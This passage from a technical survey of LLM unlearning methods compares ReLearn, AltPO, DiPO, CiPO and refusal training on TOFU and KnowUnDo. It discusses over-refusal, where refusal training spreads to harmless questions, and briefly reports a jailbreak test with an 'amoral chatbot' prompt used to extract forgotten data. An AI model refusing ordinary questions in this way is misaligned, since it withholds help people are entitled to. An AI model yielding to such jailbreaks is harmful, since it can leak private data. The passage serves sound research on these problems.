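KFR is useful for catching leaks, but a reply can pass for reasons unrelated to harmlessness. An invented address for Okell passes because it leaves out the real one. "I don't know" also passes, as does a string of "at"s. Gradient ascent scored a perfect 1.00 on both benchmarks this way. The threshold also lets small leaks through. If the reference answer gives Okell's email address, phone number, street and town, a reply that reveals only her phone number has a coverage of 0.25 and counts as forgetting.

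KRR is lenient in the other direction. One retain question is about what other awards the fictitious author Marco Rossi has been nominated for. The original model attributed his nomination for an international prize to his portrayal of historical Italian settings. After ReLearn, the model named the same prize but attributed the nomination to a blend of historical and psychological horror. This reply contains two of the four entities extracted from the original model's reply, which is enough to clear the threshold, so the invented reason counts as retained knowledge unless the judge detects a contradiction.

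A third measure, the Linguistic Score (LS), is meant to detect gibberish. It combines perplexity (PPL), which is lowest when the model finds every token of a text predictable, with two statistics that researchers have used to study the language of people with Alzheimer's disease. Brunet's index (BI) falls as vocabulary becomes more varied, and Honoré's statistic (HS) rises with the proportion of words used only once. Xu and colleagues define LS as a harmonic mean of transformed values, but with natural logarithms it simplifies to

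$$\text{LS} = \frac{3}{3 + \text{PPL} + \text{BI} + 1/\text{HS}}$$

In one example, the model wrote "at" 128 times. This text has a perplexity of 1.22, much better than the 7.43 of the original model's normal sentences, because each "at" is easy to predict from the last. The repetition shows up in Brunet's index, which is 128 for this text and about 8 for the normal sentences. The LS is therefore about 0.02 for the repeated text and 0.16 for the normal text. Honoré's statistic makes almost no difference to the score because it is usually above 1,000 for normal sentences.

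LS has a flaw too, because it can give fluent text a low score. ReLearn's fluent, vague answer to the same question scores only about 0.05 because its perplexity is 47. Xu and colleagues therefore also have GPT-4o grade fluency and relevance out of 5. They instruct GPT-4o that a good answer acknowledges the themes of the question without necessarily being precise, and that a high relevance score need not mean the answer is accurate. This description closely matches what ReLearn trains a model to produce.

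### What ReLearn achieved

Xu and colleagues tested ReLearn with the Llama 2 chat model on KnowUnDo's privacy questions and on TOFU's 10% task. They regard NPO with ordinary retain training as the best baseline. The table shows the fluency and relevance of replies to forget questions.

| Benchmark and model | KFR | KRR | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowUnDo, before unlearning | 0.02 | 0.98 | 4.90 | 4.74 |
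| KnowUnDo, NPO with retain training | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| KnowUnDo, ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 4.94 | 4.10 |
| TOFU, before unlearning | 0.03 | 0.94 | 4.88 | 4.32 |
| TOFU, NPO with retain training | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| TOFU, ReLearn | 0.81 | 0.98 | 4.76 | 3.55 |

ReLearn keeps the model fluent and preserves much more of what it should know, but it also forgets less. On TOFU, 19% of its replies to questions about what it was meant to forget failed the lenient test for forgetting. This may be partly because the replies must be relevant, and it is hard to give a relevant answer about how an author has contributed to fiction without revealing something. ReLearn's sample reply to that question no longer named the author's country, but it still praised the cultural perspectives in his work, as the original answer did.

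The retention figure of 0.98 on TOFU is probably an overestimate, since TOFU's test questions come from the training set. KnowUnDo uses separate questions, so its figure of 0.74 better reflects what a user would see. About a quarter of the retained answers on KnowUnDo were wrong.

The size of ReLearn's advantage over NPO is also uncertain. For TOFU, Xu and colleagues tried NPO at four learning rates, which control the size of each update, and kept the settings with the best balance of scores. The chosen rate was 30 times ReLearn's, and NPO trained for five passes through the data instead of two. That may be harsh enough to explain some of the gibberish. On KnowUnDo with the smaller Gemma model, the retention gap was much narrower, at 0.59 for NPO and 0.66 for ReLearn. NPO's replies to forget questions were still close to unreadable there, with a fluency of 1.85 against ReLearn's 4.87.

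Three volunteers, who didn't know which model was which, also graded the replies. ReLearn averaged 4.30 out of 5 for forgetting, 4.72 for relevance and 4.90 for fluency. NPO, apparently in a variant that updates only the parameters most relevant to the forget set, scored 4.82, 1.22 and 1.18. These ratings are better evidence than GPT-4o's, but none of the three scales measures truth, so the volunteers had no reason to penalize a fluent falsehood.

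ReLearn hardly changed the model's general ability. It scored 44.9% on MMLU, compared with 45.2% before unlearning and 44.3% for NPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 19.6%, compared with 19.0% before unlearning and 18.0% for NPO. Gradient ascent still scored 44.2% on MMLU while answering forget questions with gibberish, so a multiple-choice test can miss this kind of collapse.

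Preparing the data and training on KnowUnDo took about 240 minutes, and the model that wrote the data used around 1.15 million input tokens and 310,000 output tokens. Writing the data cost about $0.42 per benchmark. Xu and colleagues still list the overhead as a limitation, since a developer with millions of deletion requests would have to write and check new answers for each one.

They also ran two tests of whether the forgotten answers could come back. In the first, they converted the model's parameters from one 16-bit number format to another, less precise one. KFR fell by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO, but rose by 1.4% for ReLearn. In one case, the gradient-ascent model had answered a question about an author's home with only "at", but after the conversion it gave the street and city, which shows that it had still stored the address.

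The second test was a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's restrictions, which tells the model to play an amoral chatbot. KFR fell by 5.0% for gradient ascent and 9.1% for NPO, and rose by 6.9% for ReLearn. The test used only one well-known jailbreak, and an attacker might try many others. Both tests also measure only the model's output, so they don't show whether it still stores the address.

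Examining the model's layers doesn't settle this either. Xu and colleagues read off the words each layer favoured as the model completed a sentence about an author's mailing address. The original model moved from general ideas such as "location" to the address itself. The NPO model reached "address" before the twentieth layer and then produced only "at". The ReLearn model kept related words such as "located", so it still represented the meaning of the prompt, but it never reached the actual address, at least for that prompt.

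Training on vague answers can also repair a damaged model. When Xu and colleagues applied ReLearn to a model already treated with NPO, retention and language quality improved a lot, but retention stayed below that of a model treated with ReLearn alone. It is therefore better to use ReLearn from the start than to use it to repair damage from NPO.

This evidence supports replacing suppression with learning if the aim is to change what the model says. The evidence that the data's influence has gone is much weaker. Xu and colleagues include no retrained reference model and don't report TOFU's forget quality, and positive training on its own can fail a comparison with a retrained model. The results also come from the team that designed the method, the measures and the judge's instructions.

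Later work still trains the model toward a target response but changes what that response contains. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) pairs each forget question with a written chain of reasoning and an explicit refusal, both generated by a DeepSeek reasoning model. The reasoning is meant to teach the model why a question falls within the scope of what it should forget, and the refusal shows it what to say. An explicit refusal also avoids the confusion that ReLearn's vague answers can cause.

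### Keeping gradient ascent and adding harmless answers

A developer might combine the two approaches. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that raises the model's loss on the forgotten answer and trains it on several harmless ones in the same step. The harmless answers, called normal data, are either similar examples from the retain set, with "I don't know" as a fallback, or texts written by GPT-4o mini.

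The method borrows from label smoothing, a technique that spreads a little of the training signal from the correct answer to the others. With one forget answer and $K-1$ normal ones, a number $r$ called the smoothing rate sets the weights:

$$w_{\text{forget}} = -\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,r\right), \qquad w_{\text{normal}} = -\frac{r}{K} \ \text{ for each normal answer}$$

The model learns answers with a positive weight and unlearns those with a negative weight. At $r = 0$, the formula reduces to plain gradient ascent. The model learns the normal answers only when $r$ is negative. A positive $r$ gives them a negative weight, so the model unlearns them too. For example, with two normal answers and $r = -2$, each normal answer gets a weight of about $+0.67$ and the forget answer gets about $-2.33$.

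Those weights add up to $-1$ for any $r$, so the push away from the old answer is always stronger than the pull towards the new ones. The normal answers can change the direction of gradient ascent, but they can't stop it, because the loss still has no lower limit.

Pang and colleagues tested this on the 1% TOFU task, where a forget quality above 0.05 counts as a pass. For OPT-2.7B, a small open model, the score rose from 0.054 under gradient ascent to 0.405 at the best smoothing rates, with a small loss of utility. For Phi-1.5 it rose from 0.054 to 0.097. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the score stayed at 0.007 with similar retain examples and reached 0.266 only when GPT-4o mini wrote the normal answers. Phi-1.5 did worse with those answers than under plain gradient ascent. The best results on OPT and Llama came at strongly negative rates, as the formula would suggest.

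The instability appeared again in tests of removing passages of a Harry Potter novel. On OPT-2.7B, gradient ascent raised perplexity on ordinary text from about 16 to about $10^{71}$. The best smoothed version reduced it to about 670,000, but the model was still broken. With a milder smoothing rate, perplexity was above $10^{72}$, and the model got a perfect score on the forgetting measure because it could no longer produce sentences, including the novel's.

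On MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles, the method removed all measured knowledge of the forget set but scored 1.95 for knowledge of the retain set, compared with 55.0 for the retrained model. Gradient ascent did worse, scoring 0. Pang and colleagues count 1.95 as a pass because their criterion only requires a score other than zero.

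## Can a plausible alternative answer remove a fact without teaching a falsehood?

Pang and colleagues mixed harmless answers into gradient ascent, and some of their models still broke down because nothing limited the push away from the old answer. Alternate preference optimization (AltPO), which Mekala and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025, also makes the old answer less likely and a new one more likely, but it does both with a preference loss, which levels off. ReLearn would make a model vague about Tomasin Okell's email address, while AltPO would make it give a wrong one.

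### Where the wrong answers come from

Mekala and colleagues have the model generate wrong answers before it unlearns the true ones. They give it a question from the forget set with the true answer, and ask for another version that changes the details to other plausible facts. They sample five alternative answers for each question.

One of TOFU's fictitious authors, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, has a father who is a civil engineer and a mother who is unemployed. In the model's five alternative answers, her father is a florist, a chef (twice), a dentist and an audiologist, and her mother's job changes along with his. These answers deliberately match the original's length and style. Mekala and colleagues argue that "I don't know" is so unlike the model's usual answers that training has to change the parameters more drastically to produce it, which makes the model's writing worse.

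Sampled alternatives can still repeat each other. Two of the five answers about Hsiao's parents are identical. In two of the five answers about another author, his father is a painter and his mother is an author. Training reinforces whatever the alternatives share, so the model may learn a shared detail nearly as firmly as it once learned the real one.

A model that follows instructions badly may also leave the true detail in its "alternative". A developer could avoid this by having an earlier copy of the model, or a different model that never saw the forget set, write the alternatives. Mekala and colleagues took the alternatives from the base Llama 2 model, which knew nothing about TOFU's fictional authors, and forget quality barely changed (0.71 instead of 0.74).

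### The loss, with numbers

Write $y_f$ for the true answer to a forget question and $y_a$ for one of the alternatives. The loss is

$$L_{\text{AltPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_a \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_f \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_f \mid x)}\right)\right] + w_r\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The objective has two parts. The first is DPO with the alternative as the preferred answer and the same doubled constant as NPO, averaged over questions and alternatives. The second is ordinary training on the retain set. If the preferred answer is "I don't know" instead, the method is called IdkPO.

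Suppose a model gives Okell's real address with probability 0.90 and the invented tomasin@example.net with probability 0.001, and that $\beta = 0.1$, the largest value Mekala and colleagues tried. Before training, both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are zero. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the loss is $20 \times 0.693$, or about 13.9.

After some training, the probability of the real address has dropped to 0.09, a tenth of its starting value, and that of the invented one has risen a hundredfold to 0.10. The number inside $\sigma$ is now $0.1 \times (4.61 + 2.30) = 0.69$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.67 and the loss is about 8.1. The strength of the push on the two answers, $2(1-\sigma)$, has fallen from 1 to 0.67. With $\beta = 1$ it would be 0.002. A small $\beta$ therefore keeps the training going for much longer, although the loss still can't fall below zero.

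This part of the loss depends only on the combined change in the two probabilities. If the probability of the invented address had risen a thousandfold, from 0.00005 to 0.05, while that of the real one stayed at 0.90, the loss would also be 8.1, and the model would still give the real address nine times in ten. Each update adjusts both probabilities, so this shouldn't last, but a falling loss doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything.

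Suppose the same updates also cut the probability of "Pablo Picasso" as the painter of *Guernica* from 0.95 to 0.50. The ordinary loss on that answer rises from 0.05 to 0.69. With $w_r = 5$, the highest weight tried, this adds 3.2 to the total loss, cancelling more than half of the 5.7 gained on the forget term. Mekala and colleagues think this protection matters a great deal. Jin and colleagues had tried training a similar preference for made-up facts in RWKU, which resulted in poor utility. Mekala and colleagues attribute that result to the model learning to hallucinate about everyone, because there was no retain term to limit the hallucination to the forget targets.

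### What AltPO achieved on TOFU

Mekala and colleagues added two scores to TOFU's own, both for what a model writes about forgotten authors.

*Forget utility* is the average score the GPT-4o mini judge gives replies for coherence and consistency. The judge gives a 0 to gibberish and to replies that change the person's name, for example from Mohit Khasran to Mohit Khasranav. It gives a 1 to clear refusals. It also gives a 1 to fluent falsehoods, because its instructions don't cover truth.

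*Cleanness indistinguishability* is a p-value and, as with forget quality, a value above 0.05 is a pass. A small classifier estimates the probability that each reply is not gibberish, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares these estimates for the unlearned model and the retrained reference model. The test is so sensitive that even the original model, which writes coherent replies, fails it on the 10% task.

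The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on TOFU's 10% task, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget utility | Cleanness indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | $2.2\times10^{-20}$ | 0.62 | 1.00 | $1.7\times10^{-4}$ |
| Retrained reference model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NPO with retain term | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 | $1.5\times10^{-13}$ |
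| IdkPO | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 | $1.5\times10^{-26}$ |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

All three methods pass on forget quality, and the gap between 0.74 and 0.68 means very little for a p-value. The gap is smaller on the 5% task, where AltPO scores 0.26 and NPO 0.24. AltPO's main advantage is that its answers are readable. Asked about the job of Hsiao's father, the NPO model produced a string of broken words. Asked a similar question, the AltPO model replied fluently but falsely that her father was a well-known actor and her mother a dedicated military officer. AltPO loses points on forget utility mainly because it sometimes alters a name slightly.

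IdkPO's score of 0.65 is surprising because a refusal counts as a sensible reply, but the model didn't always refuse. When asked about the profession of another author's father, it answered "hh alloof. hopefully." Its forget utility on the 1% task was 1.00, so the breakdown seems to come with larger forget sets.

Mekala and colleagues report NPO's forget utility on the 10% task as 0.20 in the main results and 0.52 in the ablation study, and they don't explain the difference. NPO's forget quality and model utility are identical in both places, so the models are probably the same and the discrepancy probably arose in the judging or in copying out the results. A few other methods also have forget utilities that differ between the ablation study and its appendix version, but by 0.10 at most. The lower figure for NPO looks more reliable because the appendix repeats it with a spread of only 0.007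 between runs, and it fits the decline from 0.65 on the 1% task to 0.35 on the 5% task. NPO is well behind AltPO on either figure.

There are better reasons to be cautious about the size of that lead. Mekala and colleagues searched many settings for every method, which is fairer than leaving the baselines untuned, but they chose the winners by forget quality and model utility alone, so they may have passed over a gentler version of NPO that produced better sentences. AltPO also did less well on a smaller model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Its forget quality of 0.51 and forget utility of 0.86 held up, but it clearly failed on cleanness indistinguishability, at 0.000028. The ranking of methods carries over to this model, but the claim that AltPO's text is as clean as the reference model's doesn't, although Mekala and colleagues say that all the trends do.

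### Which parts of the method do the work

The ablation study tested the two halves of the loss separately, again on the 10% task.

| Training on forget questions | Forget quality | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives only, ordinary training | $2.2\times10^{-15}$ | 0.97 |
| Alternatives only, preference loss | $2.5\times10^{-12}$ | 0.98 |
| Alternatives, plus gradient ascent on the true answer | 0.14 | 0.48 |
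| Alternatives and true answer in one preference loss (AltPO) | 0.74 | 0.86 |

Models trained only on the alternative answers wrote excellent replies but failed the comparison with the reference model by a wide margin. Adding gradient ascent fixed the forgetting but ruined about half of the replies. Training on an alternative answer therefore doesn't prevent gibberish by itself. The push away from the old answer also has to weaken as that answer disappears, which fits Pang and colleagues' findings with their unbounded loss.

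The number of alternatives matters as well. *Self-confidence* here is the probability that a model assigns to its own replies to forget questions.

| Alternatives per question | Forget quality | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

With one alternative, the model barely passes the forget quality test. It probably learns to favour that particular wrong answer, whereas the reference model spreads its guesses more widely over the wrong answers in TOFU's test. It isn't clear why ten alternatives do worse than five. To match the baselines' training compute, Mekala and colleagues cut training from ten passes through the data to two for five alternatives. If they applied the same rule to ten, the model saw each alternative only once. The model trained with ten still passes comfortably, so the fall from 0.74 to 0.25 may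 not be meaningful.

The source of the alternatives also seems to matter. A single alternative from the base Llama 2 model gave a forget quality of 0.44, compared with 0.06 for one from the model undergoing unlearning.

### Is learning a new answer enough?

Mekala and colleagues conclude that a model cannot forget by learning alternative answers alone. Xu and colleagues report success with ReLearn, which trains only on alternatives but uses vague answers instead of wrong ones. Both results can be correct because the two teams measured different things.

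Suppose a model has learned to answer questions about Okell's email address vaguely 95% of the time. The real address keeps a probability of 0.01, and any particular wrong address has 0.0001. Xu and colleagues' forgetting rate uses the model's reply, which is vague, so the model passes. Forget quality uses the probabilities of answers written in advance. The ratio of wrong to right is 0.01 here, but it would be near 1 for a model that had never seen the address. If the other forget questions show the same pattern, the model fails on forget quality.

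Whether the remaining 0.01 probability matters depends on how someone queries the model. A person who asks once will almost certainly get the vague reply. Someone who collects a hundred replies has about a 63% chance of seeing the real address at least once. Someone who types "Her address is" and lets the model finish the sentence may bypass the vague opening. In that case, the real address is a hundred times more likely than any particular wrong one.

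The tests can also disagree in the other direction. NPO's probabilities looked like those of a model that had never seen the data, but most of its replies were unusable. A developer therefore needs both kinds of test. Mekala and colleagues didn't run ReLearn, and Xu and colleagues didn't report forget quality, so neither team has checked whether ReLearn would fail the likelihood test, though it probably would.

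*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a third kind of test. It distinguishes removing a fact from obfuscation, which buries the fact under new, false ones, and it classes ReLearn as obfuscation. The method it tests most closely, WHP+, has a model write passages about unrelated people, replaces their names with the name of the person to forget, and trains on the result.

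WHP+ cut the overlap between the model's replies to open questions and the true answers, measured by ROUGE-L, from 53% to 21%. But when Sun and colleagues tested the same facts with five-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 20%, the WHP+ model still got 37% right, compared with 74% for the original model. For one pair of people, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. The model had learned to answer open questions differently but could often still pick the true answer from a list. AltPO might do better, since it also trains the model against the true answer, but Sun and colleagues didn't test it.

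### The model now states falsehoods

The obvious objection to AltPO is that it trains a model to give false answers. The authors described in TOFU are fictional, so nobody minds if a model says that one of them has an actor for a father, but Okell would mind if a model told her customers that she had retired. Such a reply is dishonest under the definition that Gu and colleagues proposed.

Training a model on a false answer to one question can also make it answer other questions falsely. Wilhelm Wattenbach, one of the people in Sun and colleagues' experiments, was born in Rantzau, in northern Germany. After WHP+ training to forget him, the model said that Rantzau was a small village in the state of New York. It also answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question in the test that mentioned a forgotten person. On multiple-choice questions, the probability it gave to a false option from its training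 rose from 0.03 to 0.29. Sun and colleagues used only one training method of this kind. AltPO's retain term may prevent some of the damage, but TOFU isn't well suited to detecting it because its invented authors have few connections with the real world.

In reply, Mekala and colleagues propose using several alternatives to lower the model's confidence, then applying a filter for unsure replies. They tested the first step and found that self-confidence fell as the number of alternatives grew. With five alternatives it was 0.78, compared with 0.89 for the reference model.

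No experiment tested the second part, a filter that blocks low-confidence replies, and the results don't include the model's confidence in its correct answers about the authors it should remember. A filter works only if false replies usually have lower confidence than true ones, and an average for the false replies alone cannot show that. The average of 0.78 is also not very low. If a developer blocked everything below 0.7, many false replies would probably get through, and raising the threshold to 0.9 might block correct answers about everyone else.

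The filter also works against AltPO's goal of matching the reference model, which guesses confidently. Lowering the unlearned model's confidence below 0.89 moves it further from the reference, and a filter that then blocks its replies about Okell would single her out, much as a refusal would. Anyone who downloads the model can also run it without the filter.

To avoid writing falsehoods, Sun and colleagues instead generate multiple-choice questions about the person and train the model to give every option the same probability, so that no wrong option gains over the others. The model then refused 93% of open questions about the forgotten people, although they had not trained it on refusals, and scored 19% on the multiple-choice test, about what guessing gives. Some of that refusal came from tuning, because they adjusted the learning rate until the model said it had no information. The model's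 accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related facts that it should have kept also fell, from 77% to 63%, compared with 73% for WHP+.

### Preferring one set of probabilities to another

A developer can also set preferences without writing any answers. In *Distribution Preference Optimization*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2025) express the preference between two full probability distributions over the next token. They argue that there are too many possible replies to search for a good replacement, whereas the vocabulary is finite and already contains every alternative token.

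Their method, DiPO, builds both sets from $z$, the model's own scores for the possible next tokens. It copies the scores of the most likely tokens (roughly the top 5% of the vocabulary) into a "memory vector" $m$ and sets the rest of that vector to zero. Then it computes

$$\pi_f = \text{softmax}(z - \alpha m), \qquad \pi_m = \text{softmax}(z + \alpha m)$$

where softmax is the function that turns scores into probabilities and $\alpha$ controls the size of the change. The first set, $\pi_f$, weakens the model's favourite tokens, and the second, $\pi_m$, strengthens them.

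In an invented vocabulary of four tokens with scores 4, 2, 1 and 0, the tokens' probabilities are about 83%, 11%, 4% and 2%. If the memory vector keeps the first two scores and $\alpha$ is 0.5, $\pi_f$ gives the tokens 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%, and $\pi_m$ gives the first one 94%. The second token's probability rises from 11% to 20% under $\pi_f$ although the method lowered its score. If the second token were a capitalized version of the first in Okell's address, the squeezing effect would still occur.

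For a preferred set $\pi_w$ and a dispreferred set $\pi_l$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DiPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[D(\pi_l\,\|\,\pi_\theta) - D(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big] + \beta\big[D(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi_0) - D(\pi_l\,\|\,\pi_0)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence summed over every position in the answer. The first bracket grows as the model moves towards the preferred set and away from the other. Qin and colleagues treat the second bracket as a constant offset. On forget questions the preferred set is $\pi_f$, and on retain questions the two sets swap roles.

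On TOFU's 10% task, DiPO had a forget quality of 0.86 and a model utility of 0.57. When Qin and colleagues ran AltPO, it had a forget quality of 0.58 and a utility of 0.56, below the 0.62 utility that Mekala and colleagues reported. Qin and colleagues describe DiPO's forget quality as 48% higher than AltPO's, but forget quality is a p-value and both methods pass the test, so they read too much into the difference. They also chose the training pass with the best forget quality for each method, and they describe the 0.86 in one place as an average over five runs and in another as the best of the five. The evidence for DiPO's stability is more convincing, because its forget quality still averaged 0.84 over five runs at the end of training, while that of NPO with a retain term had dropped to 0.17.

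Results for IdkPO show that such comparisons depend heavily on tuning. Mekala and colleagues searched for good settings and got 0.37 on forget quality and 0.59 on model utility. Qin and colleagues used the same kind of loss with standard settings and got 0.0000005 and 0.05.

DiPO forgot less on MUSE-News. Knowledge of the forget set, measured by ROUGE, fell only from 62.9 to 53.2, while the retrained model scored 33.1. Knowledge of the retain set stayed high, at 51.5 compared with 54.3 before, but a model that changes little usually keeps what it knows. DiPO also scored 98.1 on a privacy measure where the target is zero, so someone could still work out which articles were in the forget set. Qin and colleagues acknowledge the privacy problem.

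Qin and colleagues acknowledge that DiPO still hallucinates, and one of their examples shows it. The fictitious Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in English. When asked about her language, the DiPO model answered that her earlier works were in English but the newest were typically in Chinese. Qin and colleagues mark this as successful forgetting, though the reply contains a false claim and also reveals the real fact. That falsehood wasn't in the training data, so leaving out false answers doesn't stop a model from producing them. How often DiPO does this is unknown, since Qin and colleagues didn't report forget utility or any other measure of the replies as a whole.

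### False answers with reasons attached

Unlearning is harder in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, because the fact being removed can appear in the reasoning as well as the answer. *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) extends the idea behind AltPO to these models. The model writes a false answer, then writes reasoning that leads to it without using the fact being removed. Training raises the probability of this reasoning and answer relative to the model's current output.

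CiPO differs from AltPO mainly in the dispreferred answer. AltPO always pushes down the same original answer, whereas CiPO has the model answer the forget questions again in each round and pushes down those new replies. If the model stops giving Okell's address and starts giving a reworded version, the next round should push that version down too. The loss also drops the comparison with the original model, because Li and colleagues don't want to anchor training to a model that still contains the secret.

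The model first goes through a warm-up in which it learns only the false answers and their reasoning. Li and colleagues tested the model at that point on a version of TOFU for reasoning models and found almost no forgetting, so training on new answers alone was again not enough.

They also ran a test with real people, using 260 questions about private details of public figures that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had memorized.

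| Model | Correct on forget questions | Leakage in the reasoning | Correct on retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 80% | 0.79 | 79% |
| "I don't know" as the final answer only | 5% | 0.64 | 10% |
| CiPO | 32% | 0.44 | 81% |

CiPO kept the retain answers intact, unlike the refusal method. But the model still answered about a third of the forget questions correctly, which contradicts the abstract's claim that CiPO completely removes the knowledge from both the reasoning and the answer. A second model, built on Qwen, gave almost the same result. Comparisons with the other baselines are hard to interpret because, on the TOFU-style test, nearly all of them scored exactly zero on school mathematics after forgetting just 1% of the data. This suggests that something other than the choice of objective had gone wrong.

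Li and colleagues graded whether the replies matched the true answers and whether the reasoning leaked them, but didn't examine what the model said about these public figures instead. Because the forget set contains real names, each successful reply may be an invented claim about a living person, and the model has also been trained to give reasons for it.

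## Can a model be trained to refuse only the questions it should?

Training on alternative answers can leave a model making false claims about real people, and imitating the retrained reference model wouldn't prevent this. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o judge the reference model's replies to TOFU's forget questions, and it classed 74% of them as hallucinations. They recommend that an unlearned model either avoid the topic or admit ignorance. The simplest way to get that behaviour is to train the model to answer forget questions with written refusals, but it is hard to stop the model from refusing other questions too.

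### One stock reply for every question

In "I don't know" fine-tuning (IDK fine-tuning), the developer replaces each answer in the forget set with a refusal target $y'$. Each target comes at random from a list $D_{\text{idk}}$, such as the hundred wordings that Maini and colleagues used. The rest is ordinary training:

$$L_{\text{IDK}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\; y'\in D_{\text{idk}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\big] + w\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

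The original answers don't appear in the forget term, so the developer needs only the forget questions, the list of refusals and some retain examples.

The preference version, IdkPO, uses the AltPO loss with a refusal in place of the alternative answer, so it also needs the original answers and a frozen copy of the original model. As with AltPO, only the combined change in the two probabilities counts. The model can therefore lower most of the loss just by learning to refuse, even though the loss also trains it against the true answer. Suppose each of the hundred refusals starts with a probability of $10^{-12}$ for the question about Tomasin Okell's address. Training raises each to 0.005, so the model refuses half the time, and the probability of the real address halves. Inside $\sigma$, before multiplying by $\beta$, the rise of the refusal contributes 22.3 and the fall of the address contributes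 0.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the forget term drops from 13.9 to 1.9 even though the address is still half as likely as before.

Yuan and colleagues tested both versions on TOFU with the Llama 2 chat model, using broader versions of TOFU's scores. Their model utility score also measures how repetitive a reply is, how close its meaning is to the model's reply before unlearning, and whether it agrees with the reference answer. Their forget efficacy score is 1 minus the average of the same measures on the forget set, excluding repetition. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

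On the 1% task, utility was 0.67 after IDK fine-tuning and 0.76 after IdkPO. On the 5% task, it fell to 0.00 after both. After IDK fine-tuning on the 5% task, ROUGE-L was 0.01 both for the authors the model should have remembered and for those it should have forgotten, and 0.00 for general questions such as where to find the Eiffel Tower.

Careful tuning can avoid this collapse, as it did for IdkPO in tests by Mekala and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues also tried LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. With LoRA, IDK fine-tuning kept a utility of 0.75 on the 5% task, but its forget efficacy was only 0.26, so the refusals had stopped spreading mainly because the model had barely learned to refuse.

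### Why refusals spread

Forget questions and retain questions usually look alike, so training on one kind changes the replies to the other. Yuan and colleagues compare this effect in gradient ascent and refusal training. Gradient ascent makes the original answers less likely on both kinds of question. Ordinary retain training counters this directly by making the original answers to retain questions more likely. Refusal training makes refusals more likely on both kinds of question, and ordinary retain training opposes this only indirectly because it includes no refusals.

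On the 10% task, IDK fine-tuning with a retain term left ROUGE-L at 0.14 for the remaining authors, but the model still gave the tokens of the right answers an average probability of 0.83. This probability is measured by giving the model the right answer one token at a time and recording how likely it makes each next token. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.95. If refusal training cuts only the first to 0.05, the model will keep the answer but almost always refuse to give it, and the average will fall only to 0.86.

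A stock reply makes the problem worse because it is the same for every question. A model can reduce its loss on the forget set by learning to refuse either questions about Okell or any question that asks for a person's details. Only the retain examples can rule out the broader rule. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work which found that unlearning most affects questions with the same sentence structure as the forgotten ones. Forgetting "When was Benedetto Varchi born?" can change the reply to "When was Donald Trump born?", even though the two men have little in common.

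Research on safety training offers a more precise account. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, even when the training data include correct answers to such requests. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, treat this as a shift in the boundary between the questions a model answers and those it refuses. For a harmless question $x$ with a helpful answer $y$ and a refusal $y'$, they define a margin:

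$$m(\theta) = \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The refusal is more likely than the answer when the margin is positive. A small training step of size $\eta$ on harmful requests changes the margin by approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \eta\,\langle g' - g,\; \bar g\rangle$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average gradient from the harmful requests, $g'$ is the gradient from training the model to refuse $x$, and $g$ is the gradient from training it to answer $x$. The angle brackets measure how much two gradients point the same way. The margin therefore rises whenever the harmful requests push the parameters more toward refusing $x$ than toward answering it.

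Chen, Hao and colleagues found this pattern in the Llama 2 chat model. The gradients from harmful requests resembled one another and lay mostly along a few directions, so they added up over training. The explanation is plausible, though the formula holds only for small steps, and they argue but don't prove that the conditions for a rising margin are likely to hold. They also studied safety refusals, not unlearning, where the boundary is probably harder to learn. A dangerous request differs from a harmless one in content, while a question about Okell may differ from a question about her neighbour only in the name.

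### Refusals that name the person

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refuse*, put that name into the refusal. Their method, the Name-Aware Unlearning Framework (NAUF), trains the model to reply with sentences such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about Tomasin Okell." GPT-4 wrote 100 templates with a gap for the name. If $n_x$ is the name in question $x$, and $t(n_x)$ is a template $t$ with that name filled in, the objective is

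$$L_{\text{NAUF}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f\cup \tilde D_f,\; t}\big[\log \pi_\theta(t(n_x)\mid x)\big] + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\; D_r\cup\tilde D_r)$$

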